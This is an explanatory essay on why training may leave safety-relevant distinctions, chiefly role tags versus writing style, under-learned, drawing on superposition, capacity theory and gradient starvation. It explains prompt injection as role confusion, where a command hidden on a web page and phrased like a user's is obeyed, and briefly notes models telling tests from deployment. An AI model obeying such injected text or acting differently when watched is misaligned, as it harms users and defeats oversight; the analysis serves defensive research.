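# Whether training gives enough model capacity to safety-relevant distinctions it never forces a model to learn

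## What it means to learn a distinction that training does not require

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers measure its errors with a loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives a small case: the model receives "I really like", and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", the word that in fact comes next. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The loss on a whole body of text is the average over its T tokens:

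ℓ(θ) = (1/T) Σ −log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections between its units. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the same quantity as average surprisal. With logarithms to base 2, it is the number of bits per token that an ideal compressor built on the model would need.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing which small change to each weight would reduce it, moving all the weights a little in that direction, and repeating this a very large number of times. In the process, the network learns to represent features, which are properties of the input, often as directions in the space of its activations (the numbers its units produce on a given input). Nobody chooses these features in advance. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models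 learn, but not what they learn".

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus. In post-training, developers adjust the model with example answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Raschka summarizes the two stages by saying that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

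A low loss doesn't show which features a model used to make its predictions. A model of English has to distinguish singular from plural, because it would otherwise make errors throughout the corpus. But it can often ignore the difference between a careful source and a careless one, or between a user's command and a command quoted on a web page, because other features of the text usually lead to the same prediction.

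### Forced and optional distinctions

A chat model, for example, receives one continuous string containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier reasoning and the contents of any web page it has fetched. Software divides this string with role tags, which mark where each stretch of text came from. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the user tag should mark a request to act on, the tool tag should mark outside data with no authority to give orders, and the reasoning tag should mark the model's own thinking, which it can rely on. The style and content of the text are also evidence of its source, since users write requests, web pages contain articles and menus, and a model's reasoning has its own phrasing. In ordinary conversations tag and style nearly always agree, so either one identifies the speaker.

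A distinction here is a difference between inputs that a model could represent and act on. It is forced if no predictor can reach low loss on the training data without it. It is optional if learning it lowers training loss little or not at all, because other cues give nearly the same loss. A proxy cue is an input property that usually agrees with the intended distinction in training but can disagree with it, such as writing style when the intended distinction is speaker role.

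The line between forced and optional is a matter of degree, and we can put a number on it. Let D be the distinction (here, whether the tag marks user or web page), C everything else in the input, and Y the next token. Compare the best possible predictor that uses both C and D with the best one that ignores D. Their losses differ by

Δ = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, D)

where H is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once the listed things are known. If C already settles D, then Δ is zero. More generally, Δ cannot exceed the uncertainty about the tag that remains once the style is known. Suppose style picks out the right speaker 999 times in 1,000. A perfect reading of the tag can then lower the loss by at most about 0.008 per token (in natural-logarithm units), and usually by much less. A distinction is forced to the extent that Δ is large. Note that Δ belongs to a dataset as much as to a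 distinction: add enough transcripts in which web pages contain commands and the right continuation ignores them, and the same tag becomes necessary.

A model can learn a distinction that training does not require. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) study a related idea in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They call a feature useless for predicting a given token if some optimal predictor of that token does not compute it, and they show that gradient descent can still build such a feature. The loss on later tokens can train the model to compute it, because a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) uses attention to draw on earlier positions. A feature can also spread from positions where it helps to positions where it does not, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Chat training depends heavily on these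 indirect routes. According to Ye and colleagues, developers leave user and tool text out of the loss, so a model's representation of who produced that text lowers the loss only through what the model writes later.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathered scattered examples of models relying on a proxy cue that works on the training distribution and fails when the correlation breaks. This has been known as shortcut learning since. The paper illustrates it with a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, moons appear in the other two corners, and the moons are smaller. Shape, location and the number of white pixels therefore each separate the two classes. The paper arranges such rules in nested sets. Many rules fit the training pictures, fewer also pass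 a test on new pictures drawn in the same way, and fewer still work when the shapes move or change size. Shape, location and pixel count all pass the test on new pictures, so a good score on it cannot show which of them the network uses.

They concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. But there is a firm reason to prefer that a model rely on role tags rather than style. Providers insert the tags themselves and neutralise forged ones that users type, whereas anyone can imitate a style. In a prompt injection, an attacker can make the two cues conflict by hiding a command on a web page and phrasing it as a user would. Ye and colleagues attribute prompt injection to role confusion, in which the model infers a text's role from how it sounds.

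### Four levels of learning

Asking whether a model has learned a distinction is too coarse, because a network can lack the distinction, contain it in decodable form, causally use it, or still use it when proxy cues disagree with it.

To show that a distinction is **absent**, a researcher would give the model identical text under different tags and find that swapping the tags changes neither its outputs nor anything readable in its activations. Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained on them to test for a property. A failed probe is weak evidence of absence on its own, because the probe may be too simple or applied to the wrong layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, describes parts of a network that affect the output even though probes recover little from them.

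A distinction is **decodable** if a probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on. The probe can succeed partly by memorising particular words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* by subtracting the score of a second probe on a control task, in which each word carries an arbitrary label. For role tags, the text under each tag also has to be the same, because otherwise the probe may be detecting style.

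The criterion for **causal use** in *Language Unalignability* (2026) is that a representation is responsible for a behaviour only if intervening on it changes the behaviour. A researcher can find the direction that the probe relies on, delete that component from the activations, and check whether the model responds differently to commands in tool text. Deleting random directions provides a comparison, because any damage to a network may change what it does. *Language Unalignability* also defines a mismatch score, which is decoding accuracy above chance minus the normalised effect of the intervention. A score near 1 means that the information can be decoded accurately but intervening on it has little effect on the behaviour. The concern applies to truth as well as roles, since *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that many features picked out by probes for truthful and deceptive statements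 have little influence on what the model does.

**Use under conflict** requires inputs whose cues point to different answers, which Geirhos and colleagues call cue-conflict stimuli. The output should follow the tag both when only the style changes and when only the tag changes. No finite set of such tests can prove that the model uses the tag, since it may rely on a proxy that nobody has thought to test. An attacker who searches for failures provides a harder test than a fixed list.

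A model can causally use a cue without following it when another cue conflicts with it. Suppose a model computes a score s = a·tag + b·style, where each cue is +1 for "user" and −1 for "web page", and obeys a command when s is positive. As long as the cues agree in training, s is either a + b or −(a + b), so the loss constrains only the sum. A model with a = 3 and b = 1 therefore has the same training loss as one with a = 1 and b = 3. Deleting the tag's contribution changes the score in both, so both causally use the tag. But if a web page contains a command that sounds like a user's, the first model gets a score of −2 and ignores it, while the second gets +2 and obeys.

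### Three explanations of a fragile distinction

When a model respects a distinction in familiar cases and loses it under conflict, the fault could lie in several places.

The network may have too little capacity, meaning room to represent features. A single feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it receives. A network with more parameters generally has more capacity, but capacity is not the same as parameter count. A distinction that reduces the loss very little may get very little capacity and become hard to separate from neighbouring features.

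Alternatively, the model may have spare capacity but too little training signal. The data then barely distinguishes a rule based on the tag from one based on style. In the arithmetic above, nothing determines a − b.

A model may also have a clean representation of a distinction but not use it to produce its answer. Source quality seems to be a possible example, since Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) remark in *The SMeL Test* that models able to name the better source do not consistently act on that judgement.

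These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Larger model, same data | More training examples with conflicting cues | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Clear improvement | Some improvement, at a cost to other features | Little effect |
| Too little training signal | Little change | Large improvement at the same size | Little effect, unless the prompt supplies the missing information |
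| Represented but unused | Probe scores may rise while behaviour stays put | Fast improvement from few examples | Improvement, especially if the model first states its judgement of the text |

The "same data" condition in the size column matters a good deal because developers tend to enlarge models and datasets together. A bigger dataset contains more conflicts in absolute number, so comparing a small commercial model with a large one confounds capacity with signal. Adding ordinary data is also different from adding more conflicting examples. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities persist despite large increases in dataset size, since many of them reflect real regularities, such as cows mostly standing on grass.

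Training on conflicting examples is the least decisive of the three tests, because every row of the table predicts some gain. Probing the model before and after this extra training helps tell the rows apart. If the probe score was high from the start and only behaviour improves, the model already had the representation but didn't use it. If both improve together and the network's size hasn't changed, the original training probably lacked the signal.

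The explanations can also be true together, and I expect they often are. A weak signal may be why a feature gets little capacity, or why no later computation uses it. In such cases, it is more useful to ask which change is enough to repair the behaviour than to look for a single true cause.

### What an average loss can hide

Four distinctions recur in the safety literature. The first is speaker role, already described. The second is source reliability, such as the difference between an encyclopedia entry and an anonymous rumour, for which polish and a formal tone can serve as proxies. The third is truth, whose proxies include plausibility and repetition. The fourth is whether a model's surroundings are real or simulated, for example whether the files it deletes belong to anyone, and its proxies include incidental signs of artificiality. This last distinction is an awkward case because a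 model can also misuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models distinguish test settings from real deployment more often than they did a year earlier, and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

Average loss is a poor instrument for all four. Let q be the share of tokens whose prediction turns on a conflict between the intended distinction and a proxy cue. Then

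L = (1 − q)·L_agree + q·L_conflict

Suppose q, the fraction of tokens that are conflict tokens, is one in 100,000. If one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 in those cases and another gives it 0.01, their losses on the conflict tokens differ by ln 90, or about 4.5, which is a large gap. But this adds only 0.000045 to the difference in their average loss over all tokens.

For a sense of scale, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit a trend to the loss of OpenAI's base models on a held-out sample of the company's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the slower rate, the difference between a model that handles the conflicts and one that fails on them equals some 18 hours of ordinary progress; at the faster rate, two and a half hours. (The share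 q is invented and the trend concerns code, so this is a ruler and no more.)

For the distinction between true and false statements, the average can even move in the wrong direction. The loss measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, so where writers commonly repeat an error, the correct prediction is the error. For speaker role, the chat-training loss excludes user and tool text. For the distinction between real and simulated surroundings, q may be close to zero if nearly all the episodes in which a model practises acting are simulated.

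This matters more now that Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, has proposed average loss as a common measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Average loss is a useful measure of general progress, and Raschka remarks on how well it still tracks perceived performance. But two models with the same average loss can differ on all four distinctions. Wang and colleagues also point out that aggregate loss cannot show when particular features appear during training or how they change. To measure L_conflict separately, someone has to write conflicting inputs deliberately and guess beforehand which proxy cue the model relies on.

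## Theory of capacity: how much room a feature receives

A network lowers its average loss very little by reading a speaker's role from the tag instead of the style. Whether it still devotes capacity to the tag depends on how training divides activation space among features. Most theory on this comes from networks small enough to solve on paper or inspect completely.

A layer that produces m activations has m dimensions, and at most m directions in it can be perpendicular to one another. If every feature needed a perpendicular direction, the layer could hold m features and no more. Networks can exceed this limit through superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The cost is interference: when one feature is active, a readout along an overlapping direction picks up part of it. (Some researchers also think that interference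 helps to cause adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network err.)

### Toy models of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Each of the n numbers in the input x stands for one feature. It is zero with probability S, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

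h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The vector h holds the m activations, with m smaller than n. Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where the importance I_i weights the squared error on feature i.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

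A smaller case shows why sparsity helps. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store two on-off features, each active with probability p, in one dimension as +1 and −1. The network decodes a positive activation as the first feature and a negative one as the second. It errs only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If p is 0.01, the expected squared error over both features is 2p², or 0.0002. Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting zero for the other gives an error of p, or 0.01, which is fifty times as large.

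In this example, a purely linear readout can explain at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that a network with a ReLU can recover almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a feature: the network doesn't learn it, stores it in superposition, or gives it a dimension of its own. Features moved abruptly between these outcomes as their importance and sparsity changed. Elhage and colleagues caution that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and much of the later work has tried to find out which results do generalize.

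### The capacity formula

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, express the capacity of feature i, its fraction of a dimension, as

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

W_i is the embedding of feature i, the vector of weights that carries it into the layer. The dot product W_i·W_j multiplies matching entries of two embeddings and adds the results, so it is zero when the vectors are perpendicular. The numerator measures feature i's overlap with itself, and the denominator adds up its overlaps with every feature j, including itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature perpendicular to every other feature and, by convention, 0 for a feature with a zero embedding. The capacities of all features add up to at most m.

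Suppose two features share a single dimension, with embeddings 1 and 0.5. Then

C_1 = (1 × 1)² / [(1 × 1)² + (1 × 0.5)²] = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

C_2 = (0.5 × 0.5)² / [(0.5 × 0.5)² + (0.5 × 1)²] = 0.0625 / 0.3125 = 0.2

The two features use up the whole dimension, and the one with half the embedding gets a quarter of the capacity.

If we change the second embedding to −0.5, both capacities stay the same, because the formula squares every overlap. But a ReLU readout can now tell the features apart by sign. As Shi and colleagues point out, capacity describes geometry and doesn't determine how accurately a network can decode a feature or whether it uses the feature at all. Capacity also differs from the number of bits of knowledge a model can store per parameter.

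### Allocation by marginal loss reduction

Scherlis and colleagues then ask which division of the m dimensions gives the lowest loss. The answer depends on each feature's marginal value of capacity, −∂L/∂C_i, which is the rate at which the loss L falls as the feature receives more capacity. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal value, λ, since otherwise moving capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal value is below λ even at zero capacity, and a full dimension if its marginal value is still above λ at a capacity of 1.

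Features share a dimension only when returns diminish, so that each extra unit of capacity given to a feature helps less than the one before. If returns increase, giving one feature a whole dimension is better than splitting it between two, so every feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

They work out the boundaries for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ v_i x_i², with fewer units than features. The weight v_i is the importance of feature i. Sparsity enters through the kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature after scaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. When k is above 3,

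- the feature gets no capacity if v_i is below 2λ/(k − 1);
- it gets its own dimension if v_i is above λ;
- in between, C_i = [(k − 1)v_i/λ − 2] / (k − 3).

For features that take uniformly distributed values whenever they are active, these formulas give the following boundaries:

| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Kurtosis | No capacity below an importance of | Own dimension above |
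|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | no shared range | the m most important features only |
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.77λ | λ |
| 10% | 18 | 0.12λ | λ |
| 1% | 180 | 0.011λ | λ |

In the last row, a feature can be almost ninety times less important than one with its own dimension and still get some capacity. If its importance is a tenth of λ, it gets about 0.09 of a dimension. The threshold λ rises when more valuable features compete for the same layer and falls when the layer gets wider.

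### What an exact reading of the role is worth

In the earlier example, style picked out the right speaker 999 times in 1,000. The uncertainty that this leaves about whether the speaker is the user or a web page is at most

−0.001 × log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 × log₂ 0.999 = 0.00997 + 0.00144 ≈ 0.0114 bits

This is the earlier limit of 0.008 per token, converted to bits. If the role matters at only one token in 10,000, the average saving is at most

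0.0114 / 10,000 ≈ 0.00000114 bits per token

or about 1.1 millionths of a bit. Without any help from style, and with the two roles equally common, the tag could be worth up to a full bit at each of those tokens. The proxy cue therefore removes almost 99% of the tag's value.

Most of the tag's remaining value comes from the one case in 1,000 where style points to the wrong role. There, a well-calibrated model that relies on style assigns the true role a probability of 0.001, so it loses log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The tag therefore reduces average loss by roughly as much as an isolated fact that comes up once in ten million tokens and saves ten bits each time.

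### Whether low value means little capacity

The comparison with a rare fact suggests that a feature worth only a millionth of a bit may still receive capacity. A fact that comes up once in ten million tokens appears a million times in a corpus of ten trillion, and a large model would presumably learn it. In the theory of Scherlis and colleagues, a feature's capacity depends on its marginal value relative to λ, which may be very small for a wide network trained on that much text.

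Chat training differs because its datasets are much smaller. At the same rates, a billion tokens of conversation contain only about 100 conflicts between tag and style. The model there seems to lack examples more than dimensions.

Shi and colleagues report that when only a fixed number of features are active at once, the width needed to store them all grows with the logarithm of their total number. The speaker-role tag doesn't get this saving because it isn't sparse in the same sense. Every token in a conversation has a role, even though the role rarely changes the prediction. A feature with two values has a kurtosis above 3 only if the rarer value covers less than about 21% of tokens. If the roles are more evenly balanced than that, the quadratic model has no shared range, and a feature of low importance receives no capacity.

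The conflict itself, a command that sounds like a user's but sits inside a web page, is sparse. A network could store that combination using little capacity, but first it has to compute it from the tag and the style. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that separates the capacity needed for storage from the capacity needed for computation. It concerns networks of fixed depth that can compute any ordered list of d′ combinations of the form "A and B", depending on how their parameters are set. The number of parameter bits has to grow at least as fast as d′ log d′, whereas the width needed to store the answers grows only as log d′. The bound on parameters applies to this whole family of tasks. It matters if a model needs separate detectors for a great many kinds of conflict, but it doesn't make any particular combination hard to compute, since a single ReLU unit can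 detect that two on-off features are both active.

### Whether larger models get there eventually

In toy models, equally important features can receive very different amounts of capacity. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the network of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks gave some features clear directions and others almost none, although the data did not distinguish the two groups. As the width increased, the represented share grew until it included every feature. The width needed to represent them all is roughly proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. Here that expression equals about 265.

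When some features are more frequent than others, a widening network represents the rarest ones last, and the critical width, at which it represents every feature, is larger. Even in networks this wide, frequent features occupy more dimensions and have less interference, so rare features are represented badly at first. Beyond the critical width, the loss from interference falls in inverse proportion to width.

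There is some evidence that real language models already represent all their features rather than leaving some out. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between token vectors in the output layer, the matrix that turns activations into next-token scores. In that layer, more than fifty thousand tokens share m dimensions, where m is at most a few thousand. The average squared overlap falls roughly as 1/m, as it would if the vectors were spread almost evenly, and the part of the loss that depends on model size falls roughly as m^−0.91. Their toy model predicts an exponent of −1 when a network stores every feature with overlap.

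If this also holds for other kinds of feature, a weak distinction in a modern model is more likely to be crowded than missing. But that is a big extrapolation from tokens, because the training loss directly scores how well the model predicts them, which makes them among the least optional features for it to learn.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, searched for individual neurons whose activations match between independently trained models. They treated a match as a sign that the neuron has isolated a shared feature. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grows as the total number of neurons to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the total therefore increases the number of matched neurons by about 41% to 62%, so their share shrinks. Matched neurons also become more selective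 as models grow, while the remaining neurons still respond to a mix of features.

Their explanation is another allocation model. The importance of the r-th most important feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1, and a budget proportional to the number of neurons N goes to making features cleaner. The number of isolated features then grows as N^(1/β), so the importance of the least important isolated feature falls as 1/N. If the model is taken literally, when a proxy cuts a distinction's importance 88-fold, as style does to the tag in the arithmetic above, the network needs 88 times as many neurons before one of them isolates that distinction.

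One of their comparisons comes close to the "larger model, same data" test described earlier. The Pythia models all trained on the same mixture of text and the same number of tokens. In the larger ones, the matched neurons responded more to code and mathematics and less to general prose. Larger models therefore seem to learn more specialized features from the same data. But such features reduce loss considerably on code and mathematics, and a feature doesn't need its own neuron to be usable. The experiment shows that capacity limits how cleanly models represent specialized features, but not that it limits their ability to read tags.

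### Where the toy assumptions fail

The features in the toy models are independent and known to the experimenter in advance. The independence assumption matters most here, because an optional distinction is by definition correlated with a proxy. In the models of Scherlis and Dravid, each feature has a fixed importance, but the importance of a tag depends on whether the network already represents style, and vice versa. Which cue the network learns first can therefore determine the outcome before capacity runs short. This effect is related to gradient starvation, which belongs to the theory of training dynamics.

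Correlated features may also share a direction. Shi and colleagues describe toy experiments in which features that are often active together take similar directions and form clusters, because each then helps to reconstruct the other. Suppose tag and style are each coded as +1 or −1 with equal frequency, and agree 999 times in 1,000. A single direction for their sum keeps 99.9% of their combined variance. The remaining 0.1% is the difference between them, which is the network's only information about a conflict. Merging the two cues would save space but leave the network unable to distinguish a user from a web page that sounds like one.

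The loss function can also change how a network of a given size divides its capacity among features. Elhage and colleagues train their network to reconstruct every feature, weighted by an importance set by hand, but a language model benefits from representing a feature only if doing so improves its predictions. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes small networks that have to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features with fewer neurons than features. Shi and colleagues report that a network of 50 neurons trained with the usual squared error learns half the features and drops the rest. When errors are raised to the fourth power instead, a network of the same size learns all 100 about equally well, because a few large errors then outweigh many small ones. Since both networks had 50 neurons, the loss explains why the first dropped features.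 A loss averaged over tokens similarly gives little weight to a large error that occurs once in ten million tokens.

Finally, the formulas describe the best allocation, which training may approach slowly or never find. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), Shi and colleagues study how long training takes in a model whose feature frequencies follow a power law. They report that squeezing the features into superposition made the loss fall with an exponent up to ten times larger than when the network learned them one after another. That result concerns the total loss, so we can't infer from it when the network learns a particular rare feature.

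Training can also mix features in a network that has at least as many dimensions as features, according to 2024 work by Lecomte and others that Shi and colleagues cite. Random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron, and regularization (a penalty that keeps activations sparse) or noise can then hold them there. So finding tag and style mixed together in a language model wouldn't prove that the model had run out of dimensions.

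## Theory of gradient descent: why one sufficient cue slows the learning of others

A network with enough capacity to learn both the speaker tag and the style of the text can still rely on style after training. Allocation theory describes the best division of capacity, but gradient descent reaches its solution in small steps, whose size depends on how much error remains. Once the network has used one cue to remove most of the error, little error is left to drive the learning of another.

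### The factor that all cues share

Logistic regression, a very simple model for choosing between two answers, shows the mechanism exactly. Let the model decide whether to obey a command, where the right answer y is +1 for "obey" and −1 for "ignore". It computes a score

s = w_tag·x_tag + w_style·x_style

and obeys with probability σ(s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function. The margin m = y·s is positive when the model leans the right way, and grows with its confidence. The loss on one example is ln(1 + e^−m), and gradient descent changes the two weights in proportion to

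−∂loss/∂w_tag = σ(−m)·y·x_tag

−∂loss/∂w_style = σ(−m)·y·x_style

The factor σ(−m) is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer, and it multiplies both updates. At a margin of 0, it is 0.5. If style alone raises the margin to 5, the factor falls to 0.0067, so the example changes the tag's weight, and the weights of all its other features, about 75 times less than at the start. In a language model, the corresponding factor is one minus the probability of the right token.

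The shared factor slows the learning of both cues, so which one ends up ahead depends on which starts faster. Suppose the tag is coded as ±1 and style as ±3, because the tag is a single marker while many words carry the style. If the cues always agree and both weights start at zero, each step raises the style weight three times as much as the tag weight. The training data don't determine how much each cue should contribute to the margin, but gradient descent makes style contribute nine times as much as the tag.

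If the tag were its only cue, the model would need about 152 units of training time to reach a margin of 5. After the same time with both cues, the total margin is 7.3, but the tag supplies only 0.7 of it. If a web page then contains a command that sounds like a user's, style contributes +6.6 to the score and the tag only −0.7, so the model obeys with a probability of 99.7%.

Depth makes the imbalance worse. Suppose each cue passes through two weights in series, all starting at 0.1. The gradient on each weight is then proportional to the other weight in its path, so stronger paths grow faster. When the total margin reaches 5, the tag contributes about 1% of it, compared with 10% in the single-layer model.

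### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It considers a class in which one feature appears in every example and a second appears only in some. The frequent feature raises the margin on every example, including those from which the network could have learned the rarer one.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a theorem. They assume a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights, a regime in which the network's features hardly change during training. They also assume a choice between two classes, and two features with a small coupling between them, so that each example contains a little of both. Each feature j has a strength s_j, and z_j* is the trained network's response to it. Feature i starves feature j if

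dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

Making feature i stronger leaves the trained network responding less to feature j. The stronger of the two features provably starves the weaker one in this way when the network is trained with cross-entropy, the loss that language models also use, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

The features in this theorem are directions computed from the network's gradients, and they need not match anything a person would name, such as speaker role. The theorem also assumes that the features are fixed, which excludes the compounding in the two-weight example, so it doesn't cover one of the more likely causes of severe starvation in deep networks.

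Pezeshki and colleagues' simplest experiment shows starvation in a network with plenty of spare capacity. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the groups, the same network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimizer, a different architecture and several standard regularizers all failed to restore the curved boundary.

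Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's output. For one example, the loss becomes

ln(1 + e^−m) + (λ/2)m²

which is lowest at a finite margin. With λ = 0.01, that margin is about 3.4, so an example at a margin of 5 pushes the weights back down. Examples can no longer make up for a few failures by becoming ever more confident, and the network does best if it brings all of them to the same margin. When tag and style sometimes conflict, only the tag can do that. But if the two cues agree on every training example, the penalty merely caps their sum. In the logistic model above, the nine-to-one division stays exactly as it was.

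They tested spectral decoupling on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so that shape predicted the label 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label on 85% of training pictures but only 10% of test pictures. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network given only greyscale pictures. When the researchers removed the digits' shapes and left only the colour, the ordinary and decoupled networks both scored 9.4%. Both had therefore learned colour, but the decoupled network had also learned enough about shape to classify most test pictures correctly when colour was misleading.

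The gap is weaker evidence for starvation than it appears. Colour was the more predictive cue in training, so even a perfect predictor of the training labels would have followed colour whenever the two cues disagreed. The researchers also tuned every method on the test environment, which they acknowledge isn't valid in general.

Their experiment with photographs of celebrities is closer to the case of tag and style. The model had to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. Accuracy on blond men rose from 40% with ordinary training to 83% with a variant of the penalty, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The variant has four settings, tuned separately for the two hair colours. A competing method, which requires labels showing which training pictures belong to the rare group, reached 88% on blond men.

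Starvation can also be useful, because failing to learn weaker cues protects a network from overfitting if the dominant cue stays reliable after training. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chess book that marks each best move with a red arrow. A network can follow the arrows without learning chess, and they see its failure to learn chess as the problem, rather than its use of the arrows.

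### Rare conflicts and memorisation

An example in which style and the tag conflict still produces a large gradient. If style gives ordinary examples a margin of 5, it gives a conflicting example a margin of about −5, where the factor σ(−m) is 0.993. One conflicting example therefore contributes as much to the gradient on the tag's weight as 148 ordinary examples.

Suppose again that one example in 1,000 is a conflict. The style weight keeps growing until the total margin on ordinary examples is about 7, when the 999 ordinary examples push the weight up about as hard as the single conflict pushes it down. Both kinds of example push the tag's weight up, but their combined push per thousand examples is then only about 2, compared with 500 at the start of training. In the logistic model, the tag eventually overtakes style, but reaching that contribution takes roughly 40 times as long as it would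 if style were absent.

A large network can also remove the error by memorising the conversations that contain a conflict. Each contains names, phrases and other details that occur nowhere else, and the network can attach the right answer to those. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) points out that a network that reads only colour can't give different labels to two pictures of the same colour, so it has to fit noise to classify the exceptions. Once a network has memorised a conflict, the margin on that example is high, the factor falls towards zero, and the example stops helping the network learn the tag.

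The coloured digits show signs of this. A predictor that made the best use of colour and shape would get 85% of the training labels right, because the remaining errors are random. Pezeshki and colleagues' ordinary network got 91.1%, so it must have memorised some of the exceptions, and it still failed the test.

Whether a network learns the rule or memorises depends partly on how many different conflicts it sees. Every conflict pushes on the tag's weight, including those in which a detail unique to one conversation is absent. With 100 conflicts, about the number estimated earlier for a billion tokens of chat, the tag gets at least 100 times as many pushes as any such detail. But a thousand of these details in one conversation, each as strong as the tag, would together fix that conversation's answer faster than the tag would. Repeating the same 100 conflicts strengthens the rule and memorisation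 equally, whereas adding new ones favours the rule.

### Whether batch noise favours the intended cue

Each training step usually computes the gradient on a small random sample of the dataset, called a mini-batch, which adds noise to the path of training. Li and colleagues argue that this noise can determine which cue the model comes to rely on.

Their model of training comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population as more players adopt the successful ones. Each training example is a player. Its strategy is the direction in which its gradient pushes the weights, either towards a part of the network that detects the core feature, which always predicts the right answer, or towards a part that detects the shortcut. Its payoff is the drop in its own loss after the update. Each example also has a small probability of switching strategy at random.

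The payoffs depend on what the other examples do. If training has so far strengthened the shortcut part four times as much as the core part (0.4 against 0.1 in their units), and the interference between the two parts is 0.5, their formula gives:

| The example pushes towards | Payoff if the others push towards the core feature | Payoff if the others push towards the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 1.10 | −0.55 |
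| Shortcut | 0.275 | 0.55 |

An example's payoff is highest when all examples push towards the core feature and lowest when it does so alone. Pushing towards the core feature gives a higher payoff than pushing towards the shortcut only when at least 57% of examples already do it. In full-batch training, each step averages over all examples, so more than half would have to switch together. Li and colleagues prove that the population then settles on the shortcut. In mini-batch training, a few core-pushing examples can land in the same batch by chance and get the high payoff there, which lets their strategy spread. Here they prove that the population settles on the core feature if the dataset is large enough.

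The proofs establish where the population ends up as training time goes to infinity and the rate of random switching then goes to zero. They put no limit on how long the change takes, and a real training run may stop well before it happens. Li and colleagues warn that if a network learns a great deal about the shortcut early on, this may be very hard to reverse. Their model also predicts that noise in the data, as opposed to noise in the optimization, strengthens the shortcut, because memorising the noise removes error that would otherwise drive learning of the core feature.

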